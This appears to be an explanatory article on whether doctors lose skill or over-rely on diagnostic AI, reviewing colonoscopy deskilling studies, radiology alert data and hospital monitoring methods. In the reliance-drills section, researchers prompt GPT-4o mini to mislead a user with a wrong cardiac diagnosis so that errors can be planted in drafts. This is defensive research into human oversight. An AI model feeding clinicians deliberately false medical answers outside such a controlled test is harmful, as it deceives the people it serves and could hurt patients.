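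They may have done so without overlooking more errors. A radiologist who prefers the phrase "no enlargement of the heart" might at first replace "heart size normal" in a draft, then decide the change isn't worth her time. Acceptability would rise and reading time would fall while the medical content stayed the same. But she could also begin to approve drafts that leave out a small fracture, and acceptability and reading time would change in the same way.

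Hong and colleagues caution that the radiologists' growing willingness to approve drafts did not necessarily affect diagnostic accuracy. Testing this would require comparing how many errors the radiologists left uncorrected in early and late batches. The study also had only five radiologists, so one who became much more willing to approve drafts could account for a large part of the change.

In daily practice, any gain in speed may take much longer to appear. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) covers two Beijing hospitals that introduced software for finding lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The researchers included only the 74 radiologists who had written reports both before and after the software arrived, so staff turnover cannot explain the results. They also compared chest scans with scans of other body parts,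 for which the radiologists did not have the software.

At one hospital, the average time to draft a chest report fell from 9.2 minutes to 8.5 in the first year and about 6.6 in the second, while other reports took as long as before. The second year was during the pandemic, when the patients who needed chest scans may have changed. At the other hospital, drafting became slightly slower in the first year, though the change could be due to chance, and the study has no second-year data. The researchers did not measure agreement with the software. Faster drafting could mean that radiologists had learned to use its marks well or that they no longer looked beyond them.

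## Do doctors perform worse when the tool is taken away?

Rising agreement with a tool doesn't reveal what doctors could still do alone. To calculate dependence, researchers test doctors without the tool before it arrives and after a period of use:

dependence = unaided performance before − unaided performance after.

A negative number means the doctors have improved.

Dependence is how far a doctor's unaided performance has fallen since before she had the tool. It differs from the gap between her aided and unaided work on a single day. Suppose a doctor finds polyps in 30% of her patients before she has any software. A year later, she finds them in 35% with it and 30% without it. Switching it off lowers her detection rate by 5 percentage points, but her unaided rate hasn't changed, so her dependence is zero. If she found polyps in only 25% without it, her dependence would be 5 points.

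Early research on mammogram software compared radiologists' readings with and without it. The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on the images, in 1998. Public insurers began paying extra for it in 2002, and it spread to most American screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether it helped in ordinary practice. Across more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists, the software improved no measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and others without it found a smaller share of cancers when they used it. This suggests that a tool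 can make a doctor less accurate while it is in use. Researchers would have needed to compare the radiologists' unaided reading over time to learn how years of use affected it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, made that comparison at four Polish centres. They studied 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. They measured the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Patients whose doctors have a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

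The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, they installed software that draws boxes around possible polyps. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor had AI, because the processor switched itself on for some days and off for others. The same schedule applied to patients who came for reasons other than screening, such as symptoms or a check after earlier polyps. Budzyń and colleagues studied these diagnostic examinations. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

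| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 months before installation | None | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| About 3 months after | Off that day | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| About 3 months after | On that day | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Across the 1,443 unaided colonoscopies, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). ADR fell for most of the endoscopists and rose for only four, but many did too few examinations for their individual results to mean much.

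Most of the fall in ADR came from the five women endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. Budzyń and colleagues don't explain the difference.

ADR fell most at the centres where it started highest. It fell by 12.1 points at the centre that started at 39.7% and by 8.4 points at the one that started at 29.4%. At the other two, which started at about 22% and 23%, it fell by roughly 1 and 4 points. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Another possibility is regression to the mean. Each centre did only about 200 colonoscopies before installation, so one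 with unusually good luck that autumn would probably have done worse in the winter anyway. This could explain why the high-scoring centres fell furthest, but it is a poor explanation for the overall fall, because the researchers did not choose the four centres for their high scores.

### Other explanations for the fall

The date-based switching gives a reasonably fair comparison between AI days and other days in the same months. But the 6-point fall comes from comparing two different periods, and the study had no centres without AI to show what would have happened anyway. With such centres, researchers could have calculated

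effect of exposure = change at centres with AI − change at centres without AI.

If the adenoma detection rate had also fallen from 28% to 24% at centres that never had the software, only 2 percentage points of the 6-point drop could be attributed to exposure to the software.

There was reason to expect a change that winter because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, and more than doubled if the roughly 400 excluded early examinations are added. Patients who had been waiting may have been at lower risk than those seen promptly. Busier doctors may also have hurried. Endoscopists do most of their searching while withdrawing the camera, and the researchers had no record of how long this took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial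 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers that an important gap because withdrawal time can strongly affect the adenoma detection rate.

The known differences between patients explain little of the fall in ADR. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, which would normally raise ADR. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to produce a 6-point fall, but the median age only went from 62 to 59. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, and Zhou suspects that unmeasured differences remain. She also notes that it is unclear from the study whether date alone decided which of the later patients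 had a colonoscopy without AI.

The results on AI days give another reason for doubt. In an earlier trial of the same device, ADR rose by about 20% in relative terms. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, a similar gain would have raised ADR from 28.4%, the rate before the centres had the software, to about 34%. With the software on, ADR was instead 25.3%, although the drop from 28.4% could be due to chance.

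One explanation is that the new patients had fewer adenomas. Doctors whose skills hadn't changed would then have found adenomas in 22.4% of patients without the software, and the software would have added about 3 points. Another is that the doctors had begun to search less carefully, with or without the software, and the software made up for only part of the loss. The study's data fit both explanations.

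Budzyń and colleagues also argue from the same figures that doctors in the comparison group of many AI colonoscopy trials may have done worse because they used AI on other patients. This would make the software look better than it is. Zhou replies that nobody can judge this without checking whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had previously been exposed to it.

Several doctors responded to the Polish study in published letters, mostly about what the fall meant. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the result as a sign that doctors were already shifting their attention to other parts of the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori were more cautious in their reply, calling their study hypothesis-generating and asking for trials to determine whether the effect is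 real. Three months is also too short to show a lasting decline in skill.

### A Norwegian trial and a Japanese study

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 endoscopists performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. When the trial started, seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025.

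The Norwegian outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp that she judged to be 5 mm or larger:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

An odds ratio below 1 would mean that doctors found polyps less often after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues report neither learning nor deskilling.

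The intervals do not rule out a moderate change. The experienced doctors started at 28.3%, and the ends of their interval, odds ratios of 0.76 and 1.12, correspond to rates of about 23% and 31%, or a fall of about 5 percentage points and a rise of about 2. The Polish interval runs from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6, so a true fall of between 2 and 5 points would be compatible with both studies.

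The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. For the experienced group, the average examination in the last phase took place about four months after the average one with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may cause a temporary decline that disappears once doctors stop using it. Comparing the first weeks after removal with later months would test this, but the trial's main results combine the whole phase.

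The size limit could also hide a decline. In Poland, doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, about 0.06. Advanced adenomas are larger or have more worrying changes in their cells, so any growths the doctors had begun to miss were probably smaller. If many were under 5 mm, the Norwegian measure would not have shown the decline. The Norwegian measure also includes sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can become cancer, which the Polish ADR leaves out. Because doctors estimated size during the examination, a doctor who began to give larger estimates could have raised her rate without finding more growths.

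The experienced Norwegian doctors may not have depended on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If they mostly ignored the boxes, removing them would make little difference.

The less experienced doctors may have improved with ordinary practice during the trial, which could have concealed some loss. Their average examination in the last phase came 17 months later than in the first. Three of them, who had started with the lowest rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after the software was removed, which helps explain why the group's overall rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, which is almost no change, but it was not adjusted for differences between patients.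 Patients in the last phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. The doctors found polyps much less often in patients with that disease. Both changes would tend to raise the rate, so they could have hidden a small decline.

A longer study from Japan found no decline either. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes the study, which covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Half the examination rooms had AI software, and the researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. They classed doctors with an earlier ADR of at least 25% as high detectors and the rest as low detectors. Both groups found adenomas more often when the software was on. In examinations without it, the high detectors continued to improve and the low detectors showed no significant change.

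The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that they update after every examination. In its simplest form,

new total = old total + result − target,

where the result is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma and 0 if she does not. With a target of 25%, each examination with an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one without an adenoma subtracts 0.25. A line that climbs over many patients shows that the doctor is exceeding the target, and a line that turns downward would be a sign of decline. This can reveal a gradual change that a comparison of two averages would miss.

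*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong because the study covered one hospital and had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI. Over three years, the high detectors may have improved through practice, feedback or better equipment, and they might have improved even more without the software. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about changes over time. Low detectors showed no significant change, but they may still have declined slightly. The editorial notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also says the fall in the Polish study was concentrated among less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was highly experienced.

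*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, interprets them less favourably. Doctors found more large adenomas in examinations without AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the boxes may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. But an invasive cancer is usually much easier to see than a small polyp, so it seems unlikely that the boxes made experienced doctors miss half of the cancers. More plausibly, sicker patients went to the rooms without AI, and the matching did not fully account for this. If so, the other comparisons between AI and non-AI examinations are less reliable too.

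### Lost skill, less effort or a different way of looking

Even if unaided detection did fall in Poland, the doctors need not have lost any skill. An endoscopist has to bring an adenoma into view, look at it and recognise it. As a rough calculation,

share found = share brought into view × share looked at × share recognised.

If a doctor brings 90% of adenomas into view during a colonoscopy, looks at 90% of those, and recognises 90% of the ones she looks at, she finds about 73% of all adenomas. That falls to 57% if she looks at only 70% of those in view, or if she still looks at 90% but recognises only 70%. Her adenoma detection rate (ADR) would fall in both cases, but a reminder to keep scanning the image might be enough in the first, while she would need retraining in the second.

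Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who become used to AI are less motivated and less focused when it is off. This is more plausible than a loss of knowledge, because the doctors in their study had used AI fairly little. The 19 doctors averaged about 39 AI-assisted examinations each in the analysed months, plus some during the excluded start-up period and perhaps others in screening. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like so soon.

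Some evidence suggests that AI changes how doctors look for polyps. Zhou describes an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking polyps. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov infer that doctors wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching the bowel wall systematically. But the experiment found this effect while the software was on. It could explain the Polish result only if doctors still searched less widely when they knew that no boxes would appear.

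Van de Sande and colleagues propose a less worrying version of this idea, called skill reallocation. If software reliably detects polyps, an endoscopist might put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing the lining behind folds or deciding which growths matter. She could then do better with the software and worse without it, without having lost any of these skills. Budzyń's study has no data on gaze or on how much of the bowel wall the doctors exposed, so reallocation is possible but untested there.

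Researchers could separate these explanations by testing each one. If a doctor fails to recognise adenomas in still photographs that she would once have identified, she has lost some skill. If she recognises them in photographs but misses them in video, the way she searches has changed. If her detection rate recovers the day after she learns that someone will review her recordings, she had probably been making less effort.

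People can lose skills they don't use for long enough. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Endoscopists who use software on half their days still practise unaided detection on the other half. A doctor whose software is always on may lose more skill, but neither the Polish nor the Japanese study followed such doctors. The Norwegian doctors used AI throughout the middle phase, but only for several months.

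### Skills that trainees never acquire

Trainees who learn with the software from the start might never develop the skills that experienced doctors can lose. Their unaided performance would then be poor without having declined, so a before-and-after comparison would miss the problem. To detect it, researchers have to compare these trainees with others who learned without the software.

People can perform well with a tool and learn little. Lenharo describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task. Those with an AI assistant later scored 50% on a quiz about the work, compared with 67% for those without one. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced endoscopists, who had all already done at least 100 colonoscopies, found more polyps while the software was on but showed no clear improvement over their starting level after it was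 removed.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies that directly compares doctors trained with and without colonoscopy AI, and its result is more hopeful. It studied six new endoscopists at one Polish centre. Three trained with AI and three without, and each had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did without AI after training.

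| | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Sessile lesion detection rate | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Median withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) differed by 5.3 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 7.6). Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's frequent alerts, including false ones, taught trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The longer withdrawal times fit this explanation, but the researchers had to estimate them for 38% of patients.

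The study had 6,000 patients but only three doctors in each group, which is a small sample for a question about doctors. The interval mainly reflects chance differences between patients, not between doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If individual doctors typically differ from the average by about 5 percentage points, two randomly chosen groups of three will often differ by 4 points or more. These groups were not chosen at random, and the trainees had various mentors, so the three who learned with AI may have been better endoscopists or had better teachers.

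Randomised trials have so far focused on how trainees perform with the software on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis, combined five such trials with 3,158 patients. Doctors found more adenomas with AI, but the trials did not show whether trainees become better or worse at working alone. The meta-analysis lists this question as the priority for future research. To answer it, a hospital could randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI and then test both groups without it.

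### If the tool is always available

Lenharo reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Some losses may not matter. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI to calculators and autopilot, and argue that clinicians can safely hand over a task as long as someone keeps the skills needed when the tool fails.

Simple arithmetic supports them if the tool helps enough. Suppose that doctors have an ADR of 28% before they get any software. Afterwards it is 34% with the software and 22% without it. If the software is available for a share *a* of patients, the average is

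average ADR = *a* × 34% + (1 − *a*) × 22%.

If the software is unavailable for one patient in 20, the average is 33.4%, well above the original 28%. Patients as a group would be worse off only if it were unavailable more than half the time. But patients examined during a failure would get worse care than before, and they would probably not know it.

The Polish figures don't fit this favourable case. ADR was 25.3% with AI on, so leaving it on every day would not have restored the original 28.4%. If the fall came from a change in patients, the figures aren't evidence against constant use, but if the doctors had changed, constant use would have made up for only half of the loss.

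The benefit of the software in daily practice is also uncertain. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. But when her unit at Stanford tried a system for three months, ADR was 40.1% with it and 41.8% without it, and the unit did not keep it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori note that many other observational studies have found no benefit. A hospital has less reason to accept weaker unaided skills if the software may not improve detection.

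Doctors may also need those skills while the software is working. Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that current systems do not alert an endoscopist when she has left part of the bowel wall out of view, and that AI has had less effect on the detection of serrated lesions than on that of adenomas. Suppose the software marks 80% of ordinary adenomas but only 20% of a certain kind of flat lesion, and that a doctor independently spots 70% of each. Together they find

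1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.8) = 94%

of the ordinary adenomas and 76% of the flat lesions. If her own detection falls to 50%, they still find 90% of the ordinary adenomas, but only 60% of the flat lesions. Most of the harm from her decline would therefore occur with the software on, in patients whose lesions it tends to miss.

Nobody yet knows whether such a decline would lead to more cancer. Siddique finds it reassuring that cancer detection did not fall in the Polish study, since cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small adenomas. The doctors found 6 cancers in 795 unaided colonoscopies before they began using the software and 8 in 648 afterwards, far too few to rule out a change in detection. A missed adenoma may also take years to become cancer, if it ever does, so a six-month study could not have detected the main harm.

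## How can a hospital tell learning from over-reliance?

Doctors who have learned when a tool is right accept more of its correct outputs but not more of its wrong ones, while doctors who have stopped checking accept more of both. To tell the two groups apart, a hospital needs to know which outputs were wrong and what its doctors would have decided without them. Ordinary patient records don't include this information, so the hospital has to collect it separately.

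### What hospitals monitor now

AI is already common in US hospitals, but monitoring is less complete. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025 and 55% used it to help interpret images. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses 2024 survey data on hospitals with machine learning in their patient record systems. Of these hospitals, 58.1% evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after introducing them, and about another 20% did so for only some or a few. These figures do not show whether anyone examined how clinicians responded to the models.

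Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe in 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Ten were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in an early trial phase. The interviewees' most common method was to compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports by hand. All 16 had experience of AI or an interest in it, so typical departments may have been monitoring it less.

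This comparison treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer. If a radiologist follows a wrong flag, the report matches the flag, and the flag is counted as correct. Over-reliance therefore makes the software look more accurate than it is.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system at the Mayo Clinic that monitors 17 algorithms the clinic's staff developed. Most outline or measure organs, or process images, and together the 17 run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff track how often each one runs, when it fails and whether the incoming images have changed. They noticed, for example, that one algorithm's weekly runs had dropped to zero after someone changed the description attached to its scans. This monitoring catches broken software, but it isn't designed to detect whether radiologists have stopped checking the algorithms' results.

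### Override and engagement logs

For four of the Mayo algorithms, radiologists can click to accept a result, reject it or send it for correction. Cook and colleagues consider these clicks probably their most accurate measure of use, but the clicks miss cases where a radiologist uses a result without clicking. They can also overstate use, as when clicks for one algorithm rose sharply because a new user was mistakenly clicking on results they did not need.

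A radiologist whom Chow and colleagues interviewed pointed out another bias in such buttons: "you often click the errors rather than the normals". Suppose doctors disagree with 100 of 1,000 outputs, and click the button for 80% of the disagreements but only 20% of the agreements. The log will contain 80 disagreements and 180 agreements, so the override rate will appear to be 31% instead of 10%. A hospital can avoid this bias by comparing the software's stored outputs with the final reports, as the pulmonary embolism study did.

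Timestamps also take little effort to collect, but they are easy to misread. In the pulmonary embolism study, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists finished reports in 30 minutes on average when they had hovered over the alert and 52 minutes when they had not. The median saving was only 1.4 minutes, so a few very long delays probably account for most of the difference in averages.

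*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) recommends breaking down override rates by specialty, ward and seniority. A senior specialist who rejects most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most may have different problems, or one of them may have none. A hospital can use its logs to decide which groups to investigate, but it still has to find out which outputs were right.

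### Recording the doctor's first answer

A hospital can ask doctors for their own answer before showing them the tool's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining both the corrections and the changes from right to wrong. With an independent diagnosis for each case, the hospital could calculate RAIR and RSR from real patients and see whether the doctors' first answers became less accurate over the years.

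Recording a first answer can take little time if the software prompts doctors for one on only a random sample of cases. In a hypothetical department, 40 radiologists together read 5,000 scans a year for suspected lung clots. If the software prompted them on one scan in ten, and each answer took 20 seconds, they would spend less than three hours a year answering in total. The software would have to hold back its alert until they answered, but the delay need not be long, because radiologists in the pulmonary embolism study had almost always opened the scan before the alert arrived.

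Most examples from medicine are experiments, such as the CORA study. The thyroid review describes one in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients using ultrasound and AI software. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the software's result and 69.2% accurate afterwards. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on who did the scan. A doctor who rejects a tool more often than her colleagues may therefore be getting worse advice from it.

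First answers can also overstate unaided performance, because a doctor may take more care than usual when she knows someone will compare her two answers.

### Hiding the output in some cases

The software can also analyse every case but hide its result in a randomly chosen share of them. The difference between the two groups is the tool's influence. For wrong flags,

influence = share of doctors who make the wrong diagnosis when they see the flag − share who make it when the flag is hidden.

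If radiologists diagnose a clot on 38% of wrongly flagged scans when they see the flag and on 10% when they don't, the flag accounts for 28 percentage points of the error rate, and they would have made the remaining errors anyway. If the hospital keeps hiding the flag on some scans for several years, it can also see whether radiologists' unaided performance is falling.

The screen has to show that the AI result is unavailable, because a radiologist might otherwise read a missing flag as a negative result. But this notice may make her look harder than usual, so she might perform well on cases where the AI result is hidden even though she checks very little when the software is on.

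Two studies used related designs, but neither switched the tool on and off at random between patients. The Polish colonoscopy centres had AI on some days and not on others. In the first Penda study, the software analysed notes from clinicians who could not see its warnings.

Hiding a tool's results deprives some patients of help, which is hard to justify once a hospital has good evidence that the tool finds dangerous conditions its doctors miss. Before launch, however, a hospital can run the software without showing doctors the results, and this takes no help away from anyone.

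A hospital can make a rougher comparison when the software fails. When the Mayo algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed, specialists had to do the work from scratch, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 minutes to 44. But software does not fail at random, and the scans that make it fail may also be harder for people.

### Reviewing agreements as well as disagreements

If a hospital reviews only disagreements between doctors and the software, it will never find a wrong flag that a doctor accepted. Experts need to review a random sample of agreements too, without seeing either the software's result or the first doctor's diagnosis.

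In the invented department, each radiologist reads 10.4 scans a month and the software flags 10.7% of them, as in the pulmonary embolism study. That makes about 532 flags a year. Suppose the radiologists reject 66 of them, and experts review all of the rejected flags and a quarter of the accepted ones:

| | Flags in a year | Reviewed | Wrong flags found | Estimated wrong flags in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
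| Rejected by the radiologist | 66 | 66 | 33 | 33 |
| Accepted by the radiologist | 466 | 116 | 5 | 20 |

The department estimates that its radiologists accepted 20 of 53 wrong flags, or 38%. If experts had reviewed only the rejected flags, they would have found the other 33 and concluded that the radiologists had caught every wrong flag.

The estimate is still imprecise because it depends on five errors in a sample of 116. The true share could plausibly be from about 21% to 58%. The department could narrow this range by reviewing the remaining accepted flags, but at 10 minutes each, that would take another 58 hours.

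Omission errors are harder to find. The software gives about 4,460 negative results a year, and radiologists agree with nearly all of them. If both miss a clot in one in 100 of these cases, experts reviewing a sample of 200 would find only about two. Later scans reveal some of the others, but in the pulmonary embolism study, only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days.

### Why one doctor's record is too short

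Even if experts reviewed every flag, they would learn little about any one radiologist. An average radiologist in the pulmonary embolism study met 10.4 × 0.107, or about 1.1, flags a month. If 10% of flags are wrong, she meets a wrong one about every nine months. Workloads varied widely:

| Radiologist | Scans a month | Flags a month | Time between wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.0 | 0.1 | almost 8 years |
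| Median | 5.4 | 0.6 | 17 months |
| Average | 10.4 | 1.1 | 9 months |
| 95th percentile | 30.3 | 3.2 | 3 months |

The 10% is an assumption. If 30% of flags were wrong, the average radiologist would meet one every three months.

To estimate a share near 50% to within 10 percentage points either way, researchers need about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² = 96 cases.

At one wrong flag every nine months, the average radiologist would need 72 years to supply them.

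**Pooling doctors** makes the task feasible. The 40 radiologists in the invented department meet 96 wrong flags in about 22 months. But two decisions by the same radiologist tell researchers less about the department than two decisions by different radiologists, because one person tends to make similar choices each time. The required number therefore has to be multiplied by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

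where *m* is the average number of wrong flags per radiologist and *r* measures how alike one radiologist's decisions are. If *r* is 0.2, the department needs about 33 months instead of 22. Measuring a change takes two such periods, or more than five years, by which time the hospital may have updated the software and some of the radiologists will have left.

Hospitals can get an answer sooner by combining their data. With the same assumed error rate, the 53,880 scans compared in the pulmonary embolism study would include about 570 wrong flags. Experts would first have to find the wrong ones among more than 5,700 flags, which was not done in the study. The result would be an average across radiologists, so it could miss a few who accepted every flag.

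### Tests without the tool, and tests full of errors

A hospital can test for over-reliance before errors turn up by asking doctors to read old scans with known diagnoses, some of them without the tool. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026), a survey of lung specialists, 84% of respondents saw a need for training sessions without AI and 78% considered it important to monitor performance over time. The answers don't show whether the respondents' hospitals do either.

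The hospital has to give the first test before the tool arrives, because it can't reconstruct that baseline later. Each later test needs new scans of equal difficulty, since doctors may remember the old ones. If a radiologist reads 40 scans on each test with an accuracy of about 85%, her score could differ by 15 points between two tests by chance alone. The average for 40 radiologists would be accurate to within two or three points, so the tests can detect a small decline in a department but only a large one in an individual.

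The same test can include scans shown with the tool's output, selected so that many of the outputs are wrong. If 40 radiologists each see six wrong outputs, the department gets 240 responses to wrong outputs in one round, compared with about 53 in a year of daily practice. The test should use errors the software has actually made, because invented ones may be easier or harder to notice.

Doctors may behave differently when errors are common. In North American breast cancer screening, only three or four of every 1,000 women have the disease, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas half of the images in a typical laboratory search task contain the target.

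Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how the frequency of cancer affects detection. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough to keep cancers rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in that session, where half of the images showed cancer.

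An enriched test may therefore underestimate how many cancers doctors miss in practice. It could also underestimate over-reliance, because doctors who notice several errors in an hour have reason to check the next output more carefully. The test is more useful for comparing the same group from year to year than for estimating how many errors patients are exposed to.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people during their ordinary work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly adds a mistake to an AI tool's output and checks whether the user catches it. The drills are modelled on phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails.

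The proposal has five steps, in which the organisation decides what kind of mistake to introduce, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for unintended harm and corrects any over-reliance it finds. With language models, the organisation can automate the mistakes. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user about a patient whose second heart sound was widely split. The model gave a narrowed aortic valve as the cause, but the correct answer was a hole between the upper chambers of the heart.

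In their medical example, software drafts replies to patients' emails, and about one draft in 1,000 would contain a planted medical error. If the doctor tried to send one of those drafts, the system would block it and tell her about the error.

At that rate, the organisation can't use drills to judge individual doctors either. A doctor who sends 20 drafts a day for 220 days a year would face about four drills. If she catches 80% of errors, she still has a 59% chance of missing at least one of the four, which would lead the organisation to flag her as potentially over-reliant.

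Failing a drill also does not show that a doctor over-relies on the AI. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone, and a doctor who fails may not have known the answer without the AI either. To tell which is the case, the hospital would have to give similar problems to doctors without the tool.

Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors raises ethical problems. An organisation must be confident it can stop a planted error before it harms anyone, which is harder when decisions are urgent or irreversible. They suggest that managers could avoid running drills during emergencies and that some doctors could suspend them. They also warn that staff may become anxious, reject good advice or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors.

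A hospital can reasonably plant an error in an email if the system blocks the email from reaching the patient. Planting a false sepsis alert or hiding one of the AI's boxes during a colonoscopy is not safe, because a doctor may leave a sick patient to respond to the alert, or withdraw the camera past a real growth. For scans, the hospital could insert an old case with a wrong AI result into the queue, much as Evans and colleagues inserted mammograms. No patient's diagnosis would depend on the answer, but real patients would wait slightly longer, and staff would have to keep the false report out of the medical record.

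Nobody yet knows whether drills reduce over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial with at least 150 medical students but did not run it. One group would answer questions alone, another with AI, and a third with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. If the third group became better at catching errors but scored worse overall, the drills might have taught them to distrust good advice.

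### Comparing sites and doctors

In a staggered rollout, hospitals introduce a tool at different times, and those still waiting for it can serve as the comparison group that the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. This takes little extra effort if the hospitals already planned to introduce the tool in stages.

The comparison is less useful for studying long-term reliance. In the pulmonary embolism study, all eight sites had the software by July 2022, so after that there were no sites without it to compare against. A staggered rollout also measures only the tool's total effect on diagnoses, not how doctors respond to its errors.

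Doctors are easier to compare when chance decides which patients they see. In an emergency department, a scan may go to whichever radiologist is on duty. If that is effectively random, each radiologist sees similar patients on average, and differences in their diagnoses reflect the radiologists themselves. If one diagnoses more clots than her colleague and also misses more, she is worse at telling clots from harmless shadows, not just more cautious. Researchers can then check whether this ability changes after the hospital introduces the AI tool.

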